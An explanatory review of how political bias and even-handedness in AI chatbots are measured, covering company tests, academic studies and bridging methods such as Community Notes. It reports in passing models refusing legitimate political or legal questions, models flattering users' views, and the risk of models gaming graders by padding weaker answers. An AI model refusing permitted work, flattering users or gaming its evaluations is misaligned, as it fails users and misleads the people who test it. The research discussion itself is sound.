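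Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany its model releases, describe newer models' results on "bias and integrity", a category broader than politics. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 performed much like its earlier models in this area. It reported the same of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and in July it called Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8. These statements are reassuring but weak, because four models had already scored between 94% and 97% on the test, which leaves little room to detect progress. By September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic was reporting safety results both with and without the system prompt, which makes it easier to tell how the model behaves on its own.

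Anthropic's *election safeguards update* of April 2026 reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time on an election test of whether models help with legitimate requests and decline harmful ones. A model could pass this test while writing better speeches for one party than for the other, so a high score does not show that it is even-handed.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

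A month before Anthropic, OpenAI had published a test that grades each answer separately. It has about 500 prompts, made up of 100 topics with five versions each. On border security, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The most heated conservative version says "Our country is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the borders safer. There is an equally heated liberal version and a milder one for each side. GPT-5, in its slower "thinking" mode, looked for five faults in the answers:

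| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismisses the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Takes up the user's slant and amplifies it |
| Personal political expression | Presents a political opinion as its own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stresses one legitimate view and neglects others, although the user didn't ask for one side |
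| Political refusal | Declines a political question without a valid reason |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI found that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. A 30% cut in scores of that size is only 0.03 or 0.04 points, and even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. GPT-5 did improve by this measure, but it's hard to know how much of the improvement a user would notice.

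All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on heated ones. They were less objective on heated liberal prompts than on heated conservative ones. In interviews for Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), OpenAI's researchers agreed there was room for improvement.

OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The rate is low partly because most questions aren't about politics. A rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 biased responses in every billion. If 1% of all responses concerned politics, it would also mean that one in a hundred of those political responses was biased.

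Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, complains that OpenAI never defines bias and instead measures five behaviours it wants to stop. Those behaviours amount to a working definition of bias, but avoiding them is not the same as being even-handed. A chatbot that inflamed liberals and conservatives equally would do badly on OpenAI's test but could do well on Anthropic's. One that answered both sides calmly, but liberals more thoroughly, might do well on OpenAI's and badly on Anthropic's, so the two companies' scores can't be compared.

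### What one pair of answers can hide

Suppose Peter asks a chatbot for research showing that immigrants to the United States commit more crime than people born there, and Yusuf asks for research showing that immigrants commit less. The chatbot gives each of them four confident paragraphs citing the same number of studies. This pair of answers should easily pass Anthropic's test.

But the evidence for the two answers is not equally strong. Ran Abramitzky and colleagues used American census records to show that immigrants as a group had lower incarceration rates than the US-born throughout the period from 1870 to 2020. To make Peter's answer as strong as Yusuf's, the chatbot must have overstated the findings of weak studies or left out better ones. A more accurate chatbot would tell Peter that most of the research points the other way, and might fail this paired test because it gave him less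 support. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models that focused on accuracy appeared biased because the facts favoured one side.

OpenAI's test could also miss this problem. It scores answers for five faults, but inaccuracy isn't one of them, and it doesn't penalize one-sided coverage when the user has asked for one side. A better test would first check each answer against the evidence, then check whether the model applied the same standard to both sides. This is harder to automate because the grader has to know the research, but without it the test can give false balance a good score.

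The choice of topics can also make the average score misleading, because Anthropic gives every pair the same weight, however much voters care about the subject. If each topic has nine pairs, a model could fail every pair on immigration, abortion, guns, policing and taxes, pass all the others, and still score about 97%. Reporting results for each topic would reveal these failures.

Both companies also grade only the first reply. If Peter kept insisting that the universities were lying, the chatbot might give in by his fifth message, and neither test would detect it. The tests would also miss bias in web searches, which OpenAI left out because separate systems find and select the sources. A chatbot might write two equally polished answers but base one on census research and the other on a campaign group's website.

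### Other languages

*Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025) released Anthropic's prompts for anyone to use, and other researchers have adapted the method. *Clash of Languages*, the November 2026 study in which the prompt's language affected neutrality more than the choice of model did, includes its own paired test.

One study's main experiment covered 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral. A simple classifier learned to tell the model's "for" passages from its "against" passages, then placed the neutral ones on a scale between them. If a model's neutral passages on immigration sit close to its "for" passages in one language and halfway between the two sides in another, then what it writes as neutral depends on the language. An advantage of this method is that the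 researchers don't have to decide what a neutral text looks like.

About 88% of the variation was among passages that the same model wrote in the same language and on the same topic, but in response to different prompts. The variation persisted when the researchers turned off random sampling, so they attribute it to the wording of the prompts. Asking for whole passages therefore does not remove the instability that made questionnaires unreliable. Testers still need to average results over many prompts, because a single slanted answer is weak evidence about a model.

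For the paired test, Gemini 3 Flash compared 12,318 pairs of "for" and "against" passages and rated 14.5% of them uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change were the worst topics for every model, with only 60% to 75% of pairs even-handed, compared with more than 82% for every other topic. Uneven pairs favoured the "for" side 11.5 times as often as the "against" side. Models also refused to argue against something almost three times as often as they refused to argue for it.

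On the three worst topics, the "for" side meant supporting gender policies, migration and environmental policies, so the pattern looks like the left-leaning tendency that questionnaires had found. Some of the unevenness on climate change may be justified if models added warnings when an argument against environmental policies denied the science. The same reason wouldn't justify uneven treatment of an argument that accepts the science but says a policy costs too much. As with Llama 4, the overall level depends on the judge. The even-handed share ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across three judges, though the worst topics and the side that benefited were the same for all three.

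### Countries at war

Counterfactual tests can also show whether a model applies the same legal standards to every country. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, August 2026) used 61 scenarios in which one country commits an act such as a war crime or an illegal invasion against another. A second version of each scenario swaps the two countries and changes nothing else. Seven open-weight models classified the act under international law, rated its severity, defended the aggressor and defended the target, which produced 5,600 pairs of answers.

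Claude Opus 4.5 compared the answers in each pair on five aspects, including loaded language, the legal standards applied and who got the blame. It gave each aspect up to 3 points for inconsistency, for a maximum total of 15. Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the team also tested countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and invented ones, such as Estrygon and Barataria. All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about these controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B.

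Much of Qwen's inconsistency came from rejecting a scenario's premise for one country but not for the other, which it did in 22% of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension. Without those pairs, its inconsistency score fell from 4.96 to 3.27. Rejecting the premise on one side only is unequal treatment, even though a model may reasonably find it less plausible that Taiwan would invade China than the reverse. A user who asks how the law would apply to a hypothetical invasion hasn't asked whether it is likely.

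OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the best score, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions of a prompt. Refusing both is consistent but would not help a law student, so even-handedness scores need to be reported with a refusal rate.

Abboud and colleagues checked their judge, Claude, more carefully than most. Hiding the countries' names barely changed Claude's scores, so it was probably not reacting to the names. Two people also graded 50 pairs without seeing Claude's verdicts. On the randomly chosen half, agreement was 0.81 between the two people and 0.69 between Claude and the people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude did worse on the pairs picked because they were hard to judge, so its verdict on any single pair deserves less trust than the averages.

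### Parties before an election

A voter who asks what a party stands for needs an accurate answer more than a balanced one. In *Polistemics* (July 2026), Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on the positions of seven German and eight Dutch parties in the 2025 elections. They took the positions from two official voting guides and gave the models a passage about each position, much as a search engine would. They then made the passages worse in controlled ways, for example by deleting the relevant passage, making it vague or adding one that contradicted it.

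Three smaller models judged whether each answer was faithful to the passage, impartial in tone and suitably certain. For the German parties, the average score was 97% with a clear passage, 86% with none, 85% with a vague one and 80% with a contradictory one. The impartiality score was about 98% overall. The tested models' more common error was to state a definite position that the passage didn't support. GPT-5.4 and Qwen often resolved a contradiction by adopting whichever passage came first.

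When given clear passages, the models treated the German parties almost equally, with scores between 94% and 99%. The gaps widened when the evidence was poor. Without a passage, Qwen scored 28 percentage points lower for Die Linke, a left-wing party, than for the rest, and it was especially likely to answer from memory about that party. Claude also answered from memory at times, but GPT-5.4 never did. Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real position 93% of the time, compared with 79% for Qwen's. Voters can't tell which of these answers are correct, and a party can change its position after a model's training ends.

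The models also toned down the parties' language, especially that of the far-right AfD. When the researchers replaced the parties' names with labels such as "Party A", the AfD's score improved more than any other party's, which suggests that the models were reacting partly to the name. A voter who reads only softened summaries could underestimate how radical a party is. Repeating the party's slogans as if they were facts would also mislead voters, so the best solution is probably to quote the party and say who is speaking.

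This result is less certain than the others. The judges disagreed most about softening, no human checked their verdicts, and the Dutch results only partly confirmed the pattern. Peters and colleagues had also rewritten the passages in a standard format, which made the language more intense. A model that softened a passage may therefore sometimes have brought it closer to what the party wrote.

### Should every party be equally predictable?

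Lerner and Yvon, writing in June, proposed a test that needs neither questions nor graders. A language model can assign a probability P(t) to any text t. If the text has L tokens, the model's perplexity is:

perplexity(t) = P(t)^(−1/L)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lerner and Yvon hold that a fair model should have the same perplexity on every party's text.

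Researchers tested five base models and their tuned versions on party manifestos, national parliamentary debates and European Parliament speeches, covering 37 languages in all. For ten of the languages, they ranked five families of parties by how predictable their manifestos were to each model, giving 4 points to the most predictable and 0 to the least. Equal treatment would give each family an average of 2. Social democrats averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalists between 0.4 and 0.8.

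The pattern is different for the European Parliament, where the models seem to favour large, established groups on both sides. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 17.7 for the main centre-left group and 17.8 for the main centre-right one, compared with 20.6 for the liberals, 21.0 for the Greens and 21.7 for members outside any group, whom the paper counts as far right.

Perplexity matters to politicians and voters if it affects what a model can do for them. Lerner and Yvon found that models tended to translate a group's speeches worse when the speeches were harder to predict. The rank correlation between perplexity and one measure of translation quality ranged from −0.43 to −0.88. These correlations are imprecise because there were only eight groups, but members of parliament have a legitimate complaint if their speeches are badly translated.

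Equal perplexity across parties is the wrong standard because some parties' language is more predictable than others'. Even a perfect model, with the exact probability of every phrase for each party, would have lower perplexity on a party that repeats the same slogans in every speech than on one whose members tell anecdotes, name villages and coin new words. To make the two equal, a developer would have to make the model worse at predicting the first party. Low perplexity isn't a sign of favour either, since a model can complete a party's slogans and then argue against them.

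The measure works better as a warning that a model may serve some parties badly. It takes few resources to run and works in any language with enough text. When it flags a party, researchers can check the translations or summaries directly. They could also see how much of the difficulty lies in the texts by comparing the model with human translators, who would presumably find some speeches harder too.

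### How training changes the scores

Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models to be even-handed by using reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits it wrote. One trait is that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. Another is that Claude should not produce rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views, which is in some tension with a test that asks for persuasive essays. Anthropic compared Claude with other companies' models but not with a version of Claude that lacked this training, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the traits contributed to its scores. OpenAI's 30% improvement is also hard to attribute to a specific cause, because GPT-5 differs from its predecessors in many ways.

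In a small experiment in August, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's 1,350 pairs to test the even-handedness of Llama 3.1 8B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader. The model scored 82.0% at first and 49.8% after it was trained on political answers written from four standpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The slants from the two sides did not cancel out. A model that has learned to write slanted answers can easily write a strong one for one side and a weak one for the other.

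In another version, every training example had a label that correctly described its slant. The researchers tested this model with the label "UNBIASED", which it had never seen in training, and it scored 64.8%. With the labels shuffled at random, the score was 49.4%, so the improvement came from the content of the labels and not merely from the extra text.

Correct labels thus reversed a little under half of the damage from the slanted data. Avoiding slanted data is clearly better, but pretraining collections are too large to clean completely, and labels might limit the harm. As a side benefit, the model refused 0.5% of requests, down from 8.7% before the extra training. Harris and colleagues caution that a Claude model wrote the training answers and another Claude model graded the results, which may have inflated the gain.

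Other changes seem to matter less. Anthropic found that letting Claude think at length before it answered did not significantly improve its scores. Lerner and Yvon found that tuning hardly altered which parties' speeches a model predicted well, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between base and tuned versions. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the later stages of training do shift a model's stated opinions. The two findings are compatible, because a model can become more critical of a party without getting worse at predicting its speeches.

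Developers may also start training on the tests themselves. OpenAI built its evaluation partly for use in training. If a grader rewards answers of similar length and structure, a model can learn to raise its score by padding the weaker case until the two look alike, without serving either side better. A second automated grader might reward the same features, so developers also need people from both sides to read the answers.

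## What do people on opposing sides accept as fair?

A committed opponent of abortion would immediately notice a weak version of her own argument, but an automated grader that compares length and structure can miss it. Some researchers therefore define a neutral answer by how people on each side respond to it.

### Maximum equal approval

In February 2025, Stray proposed that models answer questions on controversial topics according to a standard he calls maximum equal approval. People approve an answer if they think it fairly includes their side's perspective, and the model should give the answer with the highest approval that is equal across sides. People can approve an answer without agreeing with all of it, since it may include other views too.

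Suppose a developer shows three summaries of the abortion debate to people on the left and right:

| Summary | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly argues for abortion rights | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Gives each side's best case | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| Says only that the issue is complex | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

The vague summary is perfectly equal, but it does worse with both sides than the one that gives each side's best case. The developer therefore begins by discarding any answer that another answer beats on one side without losing ground on the other. Those that remain form the Pareto frontier, P. The 80/40 summary stays in, because no other summary does as well on the left. From the frontier, the developer picks the answer y with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval, s₁ and s₂:

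y* = the answer in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The 62/60 summary wins. A developer who looked only at the gap would have chosen the vague one.

The rule can give up a lot for a small gain when there are fewer answers to choose from. Between an 80/58 answer and a 59/59 answer, it picks the second, which loses 21 points on the left to gain one on the right. Maximin makes the same choice and is open to the same objection.

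Stray and four colleagues defend the definition in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* by drawing on research about mediation. They argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides, so that people who disagree can still share a source of information. They think some widely used models should be neutral, but not that every model should be.

### Testing it on 7,434 Americans

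The same team published a large test of the idea in May 2026. It covered 20 American policy disputes that are mainly about values, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, the researchers used ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, that ranged from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick each answered every question in about 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had one paragraph for each side, equal in length, and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs. There were 1,600 answers in total.

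Each participant took a position on four of the issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. Their position on an issue determined their side on that issue. On abortion, for example, people chose between "legal in all/most cases" and "illegal in all/most cases". A conservative who approves of labour unions was grouped with the liberals on that issue. Sorting people by issue mattered because most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative positions.

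Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response", from strongly disagree (0) to strongly agree (1). The table gives each kind of answer's average approval over all 20 issues and the number of issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
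| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

GPT's default answers had the widest gap of the five models, but its balanced answers had almost none, so a developer can apparently correct much of the lean with instructions alone. Grok's default answers also had almost no gap on average. But as with the vague summary in the example, some other kind of answer did at least as well with both sides and better with one on 19 of the 20 issues. Grok also had large gaps on individual issues that canceled out in the average. Its answers did better with liberals on abortion and affirmative action, and with conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

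On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on hate speech and school vouchers reached 0.70, while those on abortion and healthcare scored lower. All the models did worse on politically charged questions.

These scores are averages of ratings, whereas Stray's original definition used percentages of people. A score of 0.68, a little below "agree", could come from a group that is mildly pleased or from one in which 68% strongly approve and 32% strongly disapprove. A developer who wants broad trust should prefer the first result. Only about 19 people rated each answer, so the study is much more reliable for comparing kinds of answer than for judging any single one.

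On average, people approved of the balanced answer only slightly less than they approved of an argument for their own side, with a gap of under 10%. The gap was larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services.

When participants rated whether an answer was fair, the loss shrank to 2% or less. The researchers take this as a sign that answers can be balanced with little loss. It also means that people found a one-sided argument for their own view about as fair as a balanced answer. One side's judgment that an answer is fair is therefore weak evidence until the other side has read it too.

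### What people liked about the answers

Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, and a language model sorted the explanations by theme. Among people who liked a balanced answer, 88% mentioned its respectful, neutral tone, 72% its clarity and brevity, and 66% its coverage of both sides. About 40% praised it for being impartial even though it disagreed with them, and only 3% mentioned evidence.

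Participants gave very low ratings to 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 7% of the default answers and 14% of the one-sided arguments. The most common complaints about the balanced answers rated very low were oversimplification and one-sidedness, each in 45% of cases. One in ten objected to false balance. One participant wrote that school vouchers did not have two sides because their supporters were simply wrong.

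The team didn't report these reasons separately for each side, and it didn't vary tone or length while keeping the content fixed. The results are therefore better evidence of what people say they value than of what would raise approval on both sides. Still, a model trained on such ratings would probably learn to be polite faster than it would learn to give good evidence.

### Which way do answers seem to lean?

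The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had studied the narrower question of whether people see a political slant in models' answers in 2025. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written which, and made 180,126 assessments (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

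On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that in Google's, whose average could not be distinguished from neutral. xAI's models came second, despite the company's promises of unbiased output.

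One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model answered that abolition would promote fairness and left out victims' families and deterrence. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

Instructions to answer neutrally made models' answers seem less biased, especially to Republicans, and people rated the neutral answers as better and more trustworthy. The instructions also made the models use words such as "complex" and "careful" more often, so some of the improvement may have come from more cautious wording rather than from better arguments for the side that had been getting worse ones.

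The three researchers repeated the exercise with models available by late summer 2025. *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall's account of the results, reports that Grok now seemed the most left-leaning, and that even Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five major models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers that evaluators had judged unslanted.

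Hall concludes that Americans prefer neutral answers to ones that echo their views, but in the 2026 evaluation, people gave their highest approval to arguments for their own side. The findings may differ because people are less likely to call an answer slanted when they like it. If the same person rates both slant and quality, the answers they rate as better would then also tend to be the ones they rate as less slanted, even if they prefer answers that echo their views.

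There is experimental evidence that people mistake validation for impartiality. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people discussed subjects such as gun control with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the validating ones presented the facts one-sidedly and left people more extreme and more certain.

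### Can automated graders stand in for people?

Because surveys of this size are expensive, Anthropic and OpenAI use models to score their tests. Hall objects that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans, and that the public has little reason to trust a company that evaluates its own models.

Later evidence is mixed. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three human volunteers and three model judges scored the political lean of 100 answers. The two panels' average scores had a correlation of 0.626, so each accounts for only about 39% of the variation in the other. This was a hard test, because the researchers took the answers from the part of their experiment where the model judges agreed least. The volunteers all came from the researchers' laboratory, so they may not have judged the answers as the wider public would.

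*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), which concerns bias in general, reports that an automated judge differed from a person about as much as two people differed from each other. Such a judge could replace one randomly chosen reader, but measuring maximum equal approval requires the average reaction of each side. A single score for lean can't provide this, because an answer with no lean may please both sides or annoy both.

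Stray and his colleagues suggest simulating survey participants and checking the simulated responses against the real ratings the team collected. The checks would have to be thorough, since Chen and colleagues found that simulated people's answers depend far more on their politics than real people's do. Simulated partisans might therefore reject balanced answers that real partisans would accept.

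### Bridging

Maximum equal approval is one of a family of methods called bridging, which reward content that appeals to people who usually disagree. Most social media feeds favour posts that attract clicks and replies, even if half the audience hates them. Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) illustrates an alternative that ranks a post both parties like highest and the most divisive post lowest. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls this principle "diverse approval" and applies it to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

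The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if raters who normally disagree both find it helpful. It doesn't ask anyone about their politics, but infers who disagrees with whom by fitting this formula to the ratings:

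predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is a constant and i_u measures how generous rater u is. The terms f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of disagreement, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, measures the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), i_n must be at least 0.40, and f_n must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

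Suppose raters on the left are at 1 and those on the right at −1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone. One note gets 1 from everyone on the left and 0 from everyone on the right. The formula fits these ratings with an i_n of 0.2 and an f_n of 0.5, so X doesn't publish the note. A second note averages 0.8 on each side, which gives it an i_n of 0.5 and an f_n of 0, so it passes. If nine in ten raters were on the left, the first note would have the higher plain average, 0.9 against 0.8, but its i_n would still be 0.2, apart from a correction for notes with few ratings.

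This kind of bridging requires enough approval from people with different views, but not equal approval. It also identifies the sides from the data, whereas Stray's team had to name them in advance. But X looks for only one line of disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line, largely independent of the left-right divide, which they interpret as trust in institutions.

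Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also barely divided them along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most along it. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish more of the notes that divide people along the second line. A note that appeals to both left and right but not to people who distrust health agencies has bridged only one divide. A developer who measures approval only on the left and right could mistakenly call a model's answer neutral when it divides people in the same way.

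### Flattery and vagueness

Rating systems often reward flattery. Maximum equal approval discourages it, because praising one side's position tends to lose approval from the other. But this works only if both sides judge the same answer. In the 2026 evaluation, a chatbot that gave conservatives the conservative argument and liberals the liberal one would have scored 0.74 and 0.75, which is as equal as the balanced answer's scores and higher on both sides.

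Vague answers are a subtler risk, because they give neither side much to object to. Stray's team expects people to mark down weak or incomplete arguments for their own side, so both groups would rate a fuller answer above a vague one. That seems likely, but the experiment didn't test it, because none of its eight kinds of answer was deliberately empty or a refusal. Future surveys could easily test this by including both.

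### People the survey misses

Many disputes have more than two sides. Participants in the evaluation had to choose between two positions, so someone who wants abortion to be legal only in the first few weeks had no group of her own. The team replies that the definition extends to any number of sides, and that developers could find those sides with a clustering method. If they represent a population by k positions, the method guarantees fair representation to any group of like-minded people that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With four positions, the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a quarter of the population, which leaves out most minorities.

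Once a group counts as a side, its approval matters as much as that of a much larger one. Stray and his colleagues see this as protection for minorities. It also gives a fringe movement a strong reason to seek recognition as a side, so the criteria for including a view matter even more here than in an ordinary summary. The team mentions that developers could instead aim for approval in proportion to each side's size, but then a majority could largely ignore its opponents.

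A small group's views can also be overlooked within a larger group. If 1% of the participants were Muslim, roughly as in the American population, together they would have rated about one answer in five. A summary that ignored what Muslims like Yusuf believe about abortion could score well with both sides without anyone noticing.

Community Notes has a similar problem with small languages. X publishes 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos calculate that the Greek rate would rise to 11.68% if Greek notes got as many ratings as others, so the cause is a shortage of raters, not the bridging rule. Across the whole platform, *Needs More Ratings* counts 178,783 notes whose ratings were good enough to pass but too few.

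Raters in a minority may also stop giving honest ratings. In September 2022 X began to tie people's right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the eventual verdict. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

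Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. The weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that raters had become fairer, but those who were active before the change shifted more than newcomers, which supports the conformity interpretation. A developer who pays people to rate political answers should therefore not dismiss raters who often disagree with the others.

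### When one side is wrong, or hostile

Seeking equal approval can also conflict with accuracy. If one side rejects the evidence that a vaccine is safe, an accurate answer will get unequal approval, and a developer could narrow the gap by making the answer less accurate. Partly for this reason, Stray's team limited its evaluation to disputes about values. The team also argues that people will object to misleading claims, so seeking approval from both sides should make models more accurate. It presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

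The hypothesis is most plausible for falsehoods that help one side, because the other side has a reason to object. It fails for falsehoods that both sides believe. In polls, Americans have often guessed that foreign aid takes about a quarter of the federal budget, when the true figure has usually been around 1%. An answer that repeated this mistake might lose no approval. As with paired prompts, it would be safer to check accuracy first, then compare approval only among the answers that pass. This fits Stray's own aims. *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), his research proposal, lists telling the truth and not manipulating people as separate goals alongside trust.

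Accurate and balanced answers can still meet with hostility. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people with strong views see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, a pattern called the hostile media effect. Stray replies that his standard requires only the best result available. If no answer on abortion can get more than 40% approval from both sides, an answer that 40% of each side approves of counts as neutral.

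This reply works when both sides are equally hard to please. Suppose one side distrusts chatbots and rates everything ten points lower. An answer with equally good arguments for each side would get 65% and 55%, and under the rule it would rank below an answer that favored the distrustful side enough to get 60% from both. As with Borda count, people could gain influence by exaggerating their disapproval. The 2026 results show little sign of such a difference overall, since the balanced answers' scores were only 0.01 apart, but participants had no reason to exaggerate because their ratings weren't used for training.
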